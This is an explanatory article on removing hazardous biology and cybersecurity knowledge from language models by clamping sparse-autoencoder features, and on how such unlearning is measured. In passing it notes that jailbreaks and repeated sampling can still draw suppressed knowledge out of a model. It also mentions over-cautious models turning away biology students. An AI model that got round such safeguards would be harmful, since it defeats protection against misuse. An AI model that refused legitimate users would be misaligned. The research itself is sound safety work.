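# Unlearning harmful capabilities in AI models by steering internal features

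## Features, steering and what it means to unlearn a capability

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model lose something it has learned without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first studied it for privacy reasons. European data-protection law lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, and researchers wanted to know how a company could comply once the data had shaped a model. Safety researchers later applied the idea to dangerous knowledge. A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and some of what it learns is about pathogens, poisons and breaking into computers. Developers would like to remove this knowledge and keep the rest. One proposal is to find the features inside the model that carry the dangerous knowledge and suppress them. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that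 goes with one recognisable concept.

Most of this knowledge is dual-use, which makes removing it difficult. Details of a software vulnerability help the person patching it as much as the person exploiting it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) quotes a US executive order, since rescinded, on the risk of models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also points out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would be far too broad. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds that unlearning could also make a model less safe, because a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. Developers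 therefore want a precise way to remove harmful capabilities, and steering features looks like a candidate.

### The residual stream and superposition

Most language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the update to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. The running list is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose lists have 512 and 1,024 entries respectively.

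A list of 512 numbers can also be seen as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, and directions in such spaces often carry meaning. With word vectors, for example, starting at "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) extend this idea to a working picture of the whole activation. Each feature i has a direction W_i, and when several features are present with strengths x_1, x_2, …, the activation is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … They concede that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. Requiring that a human understand the concept seems too strict, for instance, because a model of protein folding might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has described yet.

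The 512 entries need not each stand for one concept, because the design of the residual stream doesn't favour individual entries over any other set of directions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the entry which best tracked apostrophes carried different information at different levels of activity.

A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model clearly uses more than 512 concepts. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.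 When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses the example of a pentagon, in which neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If features 1 and 2 are both fully active, a reading along direction 1 returns 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1. Such errors are tolerable as long as few features are active together. Interference is also much easier to limit in spaces with more dimensions than a plane, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

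Reading the features back out works best with a nonlinear step. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example, in which two rarely active features share a single dimension. If one feature takes positive values and the other negative, a readout that discards negative values can recover each of them, and it fails only when both are active at once. Its recovery approaches perfection as the features become rarer, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

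Superposition complicates unlearning because pushing an activation along one direction also shifts its reading along every direction that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their small toy networks to real ones, and for large language models superposition remains a well-supported working assumption.

### Separating the features with a sparse autoencoder

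A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation from the language model and rewrites it as a sum of a few features drawn from a list of many thousands. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, write the first half, the encoder, as

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here h is the activation, for example the residual stream at one layer and one token. W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, so that W_enc h measures how far h points along each row, and b_enc is a list of offsets that sets how strong a match must be before it counts. The function σ turns weak or negative matches into zero. The output f(h) is a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from that list:

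h = Σ_i f_i(h) v_i + b + ε(h)

In this sum, f_i(h) is the activation of feature i, v_i is that feature's direction (a vector of length one in the model's activation space), and b is a constant offset. The reconstruction error, ε(h), is the part of h that the features do not account for. Unlearning methods that act only on the features cannot remove any dangerous knowledge contained in this error term.

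Training chooses the matrices and offsets so as to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₀

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation without its error term. The first part is the squared size of the reconstruction error. The second part counts the features that are not zero, and λ is the price of each one. A low price buys an accurate reconstruction out of many features, and a high price buys a short list and a larger error. Cunningham and colleagues used an earlier variant that penalises the sum of the feature activations instead of their count. They also had to fix the length of each feature vector, because training could otherwise have lowered the penalty merely by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the activations. For a sense of scale, Muhamed and colleagues worked with an SAE of about 16,000 features on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, with roughly 142 features active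 at a time.

SAEs learn features without labels, so researchers label them afterwards by examining the texts on which each one is active. Cunningham and colleagues automated this process. GPT-4 wrote a description of a feature from sample texts, and a language model used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Scores varied widely among the first five features from layer 1. A feature for the digit 5 scored 0.57, one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the SAE's features still scored higher than individual entries of the residual stream, random directions and standard statistical decompositions, though only slightly higher in the final layer.

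They also tested whether a feature affects the model's output. One feature was active almost only on apostrophes. Subtracting it from the residual stream mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model had lost the information that an apostrophe was there. This is a small example of feature steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering the activation of chosen features. The proposal for unlearning is to apply the same method to features related to virology.

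However, an SAE's features are estimates and may differ from the network's own. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values but which scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. An SAE can also split one of the network's features into several. A convincing label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, and an intervention that changes behaviour in the predicted way is better evidence.

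### Two meanings of unlearning

The original definition of unlearning is about data. Call the training data D. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence should go, and the retain set R is everything else. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the strict version: an unlearning procedure takes the model trained on D, together with F, and returns a model that is statistically the same as one trained on R alone. The comparison has to be statistical because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data give two different models. Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so most work settles for an approximate form,

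Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

in which Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R the model retrained on R, 𝓛 the spread of models that the procedure could have produced, Dist some chosen measure of distance between two such spreads, and τ the tolerance. The distance may compare the models' parameters or their behaviour. Retraining from scratch meets the standard by construction, at the price of a whole new training run.

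Safety researchers have a different goal. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that unlearning should ideally leave a model "unable to exhibit the unwanted behaviour", even under attempts to extract the knowledge, in situations such as prompting in a foreign language, or after a small amount of further training. The forget set therefore represents a subject the model should lose, and it hardly matters whether the model was trained on those particular documents. For biology, Muhamed and colleagues used PubMed papers with content related to biological weapons as the forget set and Wikipedia text, representing everything the model should keep, as the retain set.

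A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training data contained no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw something very like him because the data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. With respect to the studio images, the model is already the retrained ideal, yet it has the unwanted ability. Yoon and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. Suppose a developer has to make a model unlearn a mathematical reasoning dataset that the developer had no right to use. If the model declines every question from that dataset, it appears to have forgotten the data but keeps the general mathematical skill it gained from them.

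Yoon and colleagues conclude that "machine unlearning" should mean only making a model resemble one retrained without the unwanted data. They argue that WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge that most safety work relies on, measures the suppression of a capability. They are right that a low score on such a test doesn't show whether a model resembles a retrained one. But the retrained model is a doubtful target for safety, since it may still be dangerous. Researchers who suppress features still use "unlearning" in the safety sense, and their claims are best read as being about what a model can no longer do.

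### Knowledge, capability and tendency

A model's capabilities differ from its knowledge and its tendencies. Barez and colleagues describe knowledge as relatively localised information, such as particular facts, and capabilities as the product of many pieces of knowledge working together, often from different fields. A model might hold every fact about a laboratory technique and still be unable to work out why an experiment failed. They worry more about the reverse, in which a harmful capability emerges from pieces of knowledge that are each harmless. A tendency, or propensity, is what a model systematically does with its abilities, such as whether it answers or declines. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities from tendencies mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success at a task, whereas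 a tendency can be too strong or too weak, as when an over-cautious model turns away biology students.

Under the retraining ideal, a model loses whatever the forget set contributed, whether a fact, a skill or a habit, and keeps anything it would have learned elsewhere. The safety aim is to remove a capability, but in practice researchers try to do this by removing knowledge, because they can collect texts about virology much more easily than they can isolate the skill of planning an experiment. A known weakness of this approach is that a user can paste the missing facts into the prompt, and a model that has kept its general reasoning may then perform as if nothing had been removed. It is also hard to show that a capability is gone. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between capabilities that are completely absent, partially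 present and robustly present, and a failed test may as easily reflect a partially present capability as a completely absent one.

Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond. In the simplest version, developers fine-tune the model to answer sensitive questions with a fixed reply such as "I don't know". The model still has the facts, so a prompt that gets around the refusal (a jailbreak) can bring them out. A model that had really lost the ability would attempt an answer and get it wrong, however cleverly the user asked. That loss would affect every user, including vaccine researchers with a good reason to ask, whereas a developer can relax a refusal for users it trusts.

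Feature suppression falls between refusal and removal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies unlearning methods by their intended outcome and groups editing with SAEs with refusal training, under suppression, because the model may still encode what it no longer expresses. However, refusal training works by teaching the model a reply, while feature suppression interferes with the internal signals the model would have used to produce its answer.

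The interference can target either the model's activations as it runs or its weights, the numbers that training produced. In the first case, separate software changes the chosen features as the model processes each token, for instance by clamping them (holding them at a fixed value), and leaves the weights unchanged. Among methods that change the weights, the usual point of comparison is RMU, which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on the forget set. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use either approach. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the extra software, but their copy will include any changes made to the weights.

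## How forgetting and collateral loss are measured

It is easy to remove a harmful capability by breaking the model, so a claim of unlearning requires measuring both how much of the capability is gone and the collateral loss, which is the damage to abilities the model should have kept. Most papers on feature suppression measure the first with the WMDP benchmark and the second with MMLU, but they use these benchmarks so differently that the same method can look mediocre in one paper and nearly perfect in another.

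### WMDP and what it stands in for

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, including 1,273 on biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote it at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used only the biology questions because its small models did worse on the other two parts. WMDP-Bio has become the usual test for feature suppression.

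Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would help people build one, so the WMDP benchmark tests related knowledge instead. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. They left out the most dangerous level, which includes instructions for making smallpox. The safest level, which a model should keep, includes textbook biology. WMDP covers the level in between, which includes expert virology, methods for reconstructing viruses and the history of bioweapons. They assume that a model without this middle level of knowledge will also be unable to supply the most dangerous level.

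The questions leave a good deal out. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team dropped any that a specialist flagged as sensitive. The only questions about releasing a pandemic pathogen concern historical attacks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that the biology questions test factual knowledge, whereas real biological risk may also depend on interpreting images and using software tools. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan, but they argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. Unlearning research depends on this second inference, which holds only if the low score comes from missing knowledge.

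The scoring procedure is a reason for caution. Li and colleagues show the model a question with its options and compare the scores it gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The highest-scoring letter counts as the answer, even if the model would have written something else. Complete forgetting should give a result of about 25%, the same as random guessing. A result far below that would suggest that the model still distinguishes the right answer from the others but gives it a lower score. On 1,273 questions, random guessing would get between about 22.6% and 27.4% right in 95% of runs.

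A score of 25% on four-choice questions doesn't prove that a model is guessing, because a model that always answered "A" would get about the same score if the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. After Farrell and colleagues applied the fine-tuning method RMU to Google's gemma-2b-it, the model answered "A" on 62% of the questions, up from 25%.

### Keeping only the questions a model reliably gets right

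Guessing also inflates the score before unlearning. The original gemma-2b-it answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, or 44.0%. If it had learned some of the answers and picked the rest at random, about 240 of those correct answers would be luck, and only the other 320 or so would reflect knowledge that a method could remove.

Farrell and colleagues therefore asked each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders, and kept only the questions that the unmodified model answered correctly every time. A model that guessed at random each time would almost never pass, and one that always chose "A" would be right in only six of the 24 orders. The filter left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it. Muhamed and colleagues, who used the newer gemma-2-2b-it, kept 522 of the 1,273 biology questions and 275 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

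The unmodified model scores 100% on the filtered questions by construction, so any drop is a loss of something it could do reliably. But the filter selects different questions for each model, so scores for two models aren't directly comparable. It also keeps questions that can be answered with a trick that doesn't depend on the order of the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP-Bio right. That rule picks the same answer in all 24 orders, so it would pass the filter on about 585 questions, more than gemma-2-2b-it did, without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

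### Measuring what the model keeps

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, from law and philosophy to college biology. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP-Bio but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU. Within MMLU, accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security. An average over 57 subjects can easily hide such drops. If all subjects counted equally, one could fall from 60% to the level of guessing and lower the average by only 0.6 points.

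The choice of subjects therefore matters. Farrell et al. and Muhamed et al. both used questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging, which can reveal general damage to the model but not damage to its knowledge of harmless biology. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad et al., 2026) added a separate score for high-school and college biology. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU lowered that score by about nine points, from 76.81% to 67.75%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points.

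Researchers also disagree about which biology a model should keep, a dual-use problem that a benchmark can't resolve. Li and colleagues treat the drop in scores on MMLU's virology questions as a sign that RMU removes too much. O'Brien and colleagues exclude virology from their measures of general ability because it overlaps with WMDP-Bio, so the same drop wouldn't count as a loss.

Another approach is to measure how well the model predicts ordinary text. A model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The added loss is the modified model's loss minus the original's on the same text. An added loss of 0.1 means that the typical probability of the correct next token has fallen by about 10%. Farrell and colleagues measured added loss on 50,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For gemma-2-2b-it, clamping features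 lowered MMLU scores more than RMU did but seemed to add less loss on web text, so the two measures ranked the methods differently.

Neither measure shows whether the model can still write sensibly about the subject it is supposed to have partly forgotten. MT-Bench, which scores conversation and instruction-following, is too general for this. Muhamed and colleagues also report a variance of 0.16 in its scores across five runs, so a difference of a few tenths may be noise. Ashuach and colleagues tested the affected subject directly by giving each model 100 prompts about concepts such as genetics and infection. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for staying on the concept. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.24 for fluency before unlearning and 0.56 after RMU. In one example, a harmless sentence about viral replication ended in a string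 of "is" and "in".

### Tests of narrower forgetting

WMDP is a proxy for knowledge of a whole field. Two other benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, test whether a model can forget particular texts, which is closer to the original, data-based meaning of unlearning.

The TOFU benchmark has 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictional authors generated by GPT-4 (*Leak@k*, 2025). Researchers first fine-tune a model on these pairs, then try to make it forget some of the authors and remember the others. Because the authors are fictional, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

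MUSE uses real text, with BBC articles in one half and the Harry Potter novels in the other. It checks whether the model still reproduces passages word for word, whether it still knows the content, whether an outsider could tell that the text was in its training data, and whether it keeps what it should. It also tests larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) explains that MUSE scores knowledge with ROUGE-L, which measures how far the model's answer overlaps with a reference answer. The books half is hard because the retain set is a fan wiki about the same stories.

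Muhamed and colleagues' results for gemma-2-2b-it on the books half show that a forgetting or retention score can be very misleading on its own. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, cut the model's score for knowledge of the novels from 33.90 to 0.17, but it also cut the fan wiki score from 35.28 to 0.57, so the model lost nearly all its measured knowledge of both. RMU kept the wiki score at 37.13 but caused hardly any forgetting, leaving the novels score at 32.59.

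Both benchmarks require fine-tuning the model before unlearning, which WMDP does not. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that this fine-tuning already made models much worse at following instructions, so it is hard to tell how much the unlearning itself reduced general ability.

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, used TOFU to study selectivity, meaning how much more an intervention affects the forget set than the retain set. They define it as

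S = (Δ_forget + ε) / (Δ_retain + ε)

where Δ_forget and Δ_retain are the added losses on the two sets and ε is 0.00001, which prevents division by zero. A value above 1 means that the intervention did more harm to the forget set. Averaged over layers, their values ran from 1.08 to 5.52 for GPT-2 Large and from 3.08 to 6.06 for Llama 3.2 1B, depending on the number of features in the SAE.

The ratio does not depend on multiple-choice questions, but it discards the size of the effect. An intervention that adds 1.0 to the forget loss and 0.2 to the retain loss has a selectivity of 5. So does one that adds only 0.01 and 0.002, though it barely changes the model. With no retain loss, a forget loss of 0.001 would give a selectivity of 101. The ratio is therefore useful only when reported with both losses. Hatua and colleagues also caution that real requests to forget something have less clear boundaries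 than a list of invented authors.

### One method, two scores

Two papers on feature suppression report very different WMDP-Bio accuracies for models unlearned with RMU. Muhamed and colleagues compare RMU with their own method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which clamps features only on flagged inputs, and report that gemma-2-2b-it scores 50.00% after RMU. Ashuach and colleagues compare RMU with their method, CRISP, which writes the suppression into the weights, and report 27.79% for Gemma-2-2B after RMU.

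The biggest difference is the set of questions. The DSG figure covers the 522 questions that passed the filter, on which the model scores 100% before unlearning, while the CRISP figure covers half of the unfiltered questions, on which the model starts at 55.26%. RMU removed about two-thirds of the accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing on the DSG questions, and about nine-tenths on the CRISP questions.

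The amount of damage allowed also differed between the two papers. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues report the settings with the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among those that kept at least 99% of the untouched model's score on 305 filtered MMLU questions, which allows about three wrong answers. In the CRISP paper, Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings per method and chose one by balancing forgetting against retention of harmless biology and general knowledge. RMU's overall MMLU accuracy fell from 46.30% to 42.77%, or 92% of the original, well below the other paper's 99% cutoff. RMU probably forgot more in the CRISP paper partly because the selection rule allowed more damage.

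For the same reasons, DSG's own score of 29.64% and CRISP's 29.67% on the smaller Gemma model can't be used to judge which method is better. Comparisons are safe only within a single paper, and even there they depend on how well its researchers tuned the competing methods.

### Combining everything into one number

Because these measures pull in different directions, Ashuach and colleagues combine five of them into an overall score. They convert each to a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better, so WMDP accuracy becomes 100 minus the accuracy, and the ratings out of 2 are multiplied by 50. They then take the harmonic mean, which is five divided by the sum of the reciprocals. For CRISP on Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP-Bio:

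5 / (1/69.07 + 1/74.13 + 1/60.28 + 1/38.5 + 1/79) = 60.10

| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP-Bio | Untouched | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − WMDP-Bio accuracy | 31.71 | 65.46 | 69.07 |
| Harmless biology | 76.81 | 67.75 | 74.13 |
| MMLU | 61.15 | 59.50 | 60.28 |
| Fluency × 50 | 62.0 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Staying on the concept × 50 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| **Overall score** | **56.60** | **52.51** | **60.10** |
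| Overall score without fluency | 55.4 | 67.2 | 69.9 |

Ashuach and colleagues used a harmonic mean, which gives the most influence to the lowest score, so that a method couldn't make up for a serious failure with good results elsewhere. As a result, fluency strongly affects the comparison. RMU's fluency score of 28.0 contributes more than a third of the sum of reciprocals in its harmonic mean. Without fluency, CRISP's lead over RMU shrinks from 7.6 points to about 2.7.

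The untouched model, which has forgotten nothing, scores 56.60 and beats RMU. RMU had halved the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions, from 68.29% to 34.54%, so this ranking makes sense only if the fluency it lost matters more than that reduction. Developers might disagree about which matters more. When fluency is left out of the score, RMU leads the untouched model by almost 12 points.

On Gemma-2-2B and the cybersecurity questions, the untouched model beats every method. It scores 52.57, against 49.02 for CRISP, 44.79 for RMU and 43.33 for ELM, which fine-tunes the model to write about the subject as a novice would. This is because the small model already knew little about cybersecurity. It answered 33.90% of the questions correctly, only nine points above chance. CRISP lowered this to 27.26%, close to the most any method could achieve, but that gained it less than seven points,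 while its fluency measure fell by twelve.

An overall score like this can help researchers choose among settings of one method. It is weak evidence that the method works unless it is reported with its components and the model's score before unlearning. Ashuach and colleagues report both, which is why readers can see these problems.

### Whether multiple-choice tests show forgetting

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that whether a model seems to have forgotten something may depend on the format of the test. For example, it may seem to have forgotten a fact when it picks from a list but not when it writes an answer. Several recent papers suggest that the format often affects the result.

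O'Brien and colleagues compared two ways of keeping biological knowledge out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was filtering the training data, and the other was circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that, like RMU, disrupts activations on harmful text. They tested the models on their 868 multiple-choice questions and on another 1,076 for which the model never saw the options together and they measured how probable it found each answer on its own, corrected for length. The better approach depended on the format, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on multiple choice and filtering slightly ahead on the other test.

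Fan and colleagues tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. A separate model judged whether each open-ended response implied the correct answer. The original model succeeded on 70% of the open-ended questions. After RMU, multiple-choice accuracy was 27%, about what guessing would produce, but the model still answered 16% of the open-ended questions correctly. Two other judges put that figure at 17% and 12%. Guessing rarely works without options to choose from, so most of these correct answers probably reflect knowledge that the multiple-choice test missed.

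Open questions can overstate forgetting, though, because a model that can no longer write will fail them regardless of what it knows. NPO, which fine-tunes a model to treat the forget set as examples of bad answers, had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy as RMU, 28%, and a lower accuracy on open questions, only 2%. But its answer to a sample question was one meaningless fragment repeated over and over, and its MMLU accuracy was 46%, against 60% for RMU. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had lowered the scores for all four answer letters together, whereas RMU had mostly changed their order.

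Tests usually let a model answer each question only once, even when the question is open-ended. But language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Leak@k* argues that unlearned models still reveal what they were meant to forget when researchers sample their answers this way, and tests this on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP-Bio. If a model gives the right answer only 5% of the time, a user who asks twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

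Many WMDP questions also seem to depend on knowledge missing from the benchmark's forget set, the texts that researchers use to make models forget. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long keyword from each correct answer appeared in those texts. Only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers had a match. The figure for biology was 92.9%, but many of those matches were coincidences of vocabulary. Keyword matching is a crude test of whether the texts contain the knowledge a question requires. Under the data-based definition, a method could unlearn the texts perfectly and still leave much of the WMDP score intact. This is less of a flaw for safety, because Li and colleagues wanted methods that could remove a whole field of knowledge using only a limited sample of it.

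## Suppressing a feature while the model runs

The simplest way to suppress a feature is to leave the model's weights alone and edit activations as the model processes each token. Farrell and colleagues ran the first test of this on hazardous knowledge in October 2024. They could change a small model's answers to biology questions, but only by clamping features to values well below zero, which the features never take on ordinary text. This makes it hard to tell whether clamping removes a concept or just disrupts the computation around it.

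### How clamping works

Clamping happens at one layer. For each token, separate software takes the activation h from the residual stream and runs the SAE's encoder on it to get the activation f_i of every feature. If a feature that the researchers chose in advance is active, the software replaces its value with a fixed negative number, −c. It leaves chosen features that are inactive unchanged. The model's remaining layers then run on the edited h.

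In the SAE's sum for h, this changes the feature's term from f_i v_i to −c v_i, which amounts to subtracting (f_i + c) v_i. The edited activation is therefore

h′ = h − Σ_{i ∈ A} (f_i + c) v_i

where A is the set of chosen features that are active on this token. Zero ablation is the case where c = 0.

Suppose a chosen feature has a value of 10. Zero ablation shifts the model's activation by 10 against the feature's direction, which cancels everything the SAE attributes to the feature. Clamping the feature to −20 shifts the activation by 30, so the first 10 cancel the feature and the other 20 push the activation further in that direction. The encoder never gives a feature a negative value, so the SAE never represents ordinary text with this extra push.

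Researchers can also multiply a feature's activation by a constant, as in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, a factor between 0 and 1 weakens the feature, and a negative factor reverses it. With a factor of −2, an activation of 10 becomes −20, but an activation of 0.5 becomes only −1. The clamp sets both to −20, so even a faint trace of the concept causes most of the change that a strong one does. Farrell and colleagues tried both methods and found that clamping produced about as much unlearning as multiplying, with fewer side effects, especially when they used several features.

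The formula leaves the reconstruction error in place. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which studies features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the same procedure in a different order. It splits the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, changes one feature in the reconstruction, and adds the error back. A cruder version passes the changed reconstruction to the next layer without the error, and dropping the error by itself makes the model's predictions much worse. When Farrell and colleagues replaced gemma-2-2b-it's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without suppressing anything, loss on web text rose by 0.886, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 59%. An experiment that drops the error therefore needs a comparison run with the SAE attached and no feature suppressed.

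The value a feature is set to also matters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that interesting changes in behaviour usually required values outside the feature's observed range. Its experiments typically used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's observed maximum. At around ±100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

### One feature and one question

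Farrell and colleagues began with a single feature in gemma-2b-it, which has 18 layers. They trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on the residual stream at layer 9, using web text. The feature they studied, number 9163, was active on text about evolution, natural selection, selective pressure and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.88 in a sample of text from the WMDP biology questions and 2.6 in an equally large sample of web text.

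One test of the method used a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct option, A, was that human activities select for resistant bacteria. Option C wrongly referred to the bats' own resistance to infection instead of the bacteria's resistance to antibiotics. The unmodified model gave A a probability above 0.99.

The researchers then clamped the feature to values from 0 down to −200. Zero had no noticeable effect, and −5 had very little. Between −10 and −15, the probability of A began to fall and the probability of C rose correspondingly. By about −18 to −20, the probability of C was above 0.99. More negative values barely changed the answer but multiplied the added loss on web text, which remained small in absolute terms. The model's score on unrelated MMLU questions didn't drop at any value down to −30.

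Researchers also clamped other, randomly chosen features that were active on the same question. Clamping some of them had no effect on the answer, while clamping others changed it but caused large side effects. Only clamping biology features changed the answer with little other damage.

The clamp made the model answer wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the four options. The five correct answers were close to the six expected from guessing. Across other features and questions, clamping caused wrong answers in 2 to 24 of the orders.

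The model chose a particular wrong answer with near certainty, whereas a model that had lost the relevant knowledge might be expected to spread its probability over several options. Farrell and colleagues note that an intervention might destroy information or replace it with something else, and that they can't tell which is easier or more desirable. A less flattering explanation is that the model may simply have avoided the correct option because the clamp distorted it. Feature 9163 was active mainly on the words of that option, so the clamp left the others mostly untouched. Reordering the options doesn't rule this out, because the clamp affects the same words wherever they appear.

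### Why zero may be too weak

In a preliminary check in *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas in Gemma-3-4B-IT, zeroing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers already knew it was tied to. The paper gives two reasons why zeroing one feature understates its role. An SAE often splits a concept across several features, so the others still carry it. The model can also pick up the same information from several tokens, so it can recompute at one token what the researchers removed at another.

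*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) found much the same with a different measure. It zeroed 300 features one at a time and recorded the effect on calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The average change was about 0.01 percentage points.

A negative clamp could make up for features that the researchers missed. Suppose an SAE splits a concept into three features that point in nearly the same direction, each active at 10, so later layers receive the concept at a strength of about 30. Zeroing one feature leaves about 20. Clamping it to −20 instead gives −20 + 10 + 10 = 0, which removes the concept. But the right value would vary from token to token. On a token where only the clamped feature was active, the same clamp would leave the concept at −20.

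*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, treats zero ablation as a stricter test than steering because zeroing removes a concept's influence only if researchers have found all the features that represent it. Steering a few important features can change what a model does even when many other features also carry the concept. A successful negative clamp is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found where the model stores its knowledge.

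### Ten, twenty and fifty features

One feature covers only a small part of the biology in WMDP. Farrell and colleagues next clamped groups of 10, 20 and 50 features in gemma-2-2b-it, using a layer 3 SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. They chose features that were often active on text related to biological weapons but rarely on Wikipedia, and compared the results with RMU at a range of settings.

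Clamping and RMU could reach similar accuracy on the filtered biology questions, but clamping did worse on MMLU and apparently better on web text. Clamping 10 features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of features made no clear difference to the MMLU results. Clamping more features increases the total shift in the activation. If ten features are active on a token and each shifts the activation by 30 at right angles to the others, the combined shift is about 95.

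The two measures of collateral loss probably differ because clamping affects few tokens, but strongly. The selection rule favoured features that are inactive on most ordinary text, where the clamp does nothing, so the average loss stays low. But the model can get a multiple-choice question wrong if the clamp affects a few important words. One of the four MMLU subjects was human aging, which shares medical vocabulary with the biology questions.

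Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way researchers intervene on them would have to improve considerably for this approach to match fine-tuning. That was a fair conclusion from their results, though later researchers reduced the side effects by limiting when the clamp applies.

### Replacing the feature's direction with a random one

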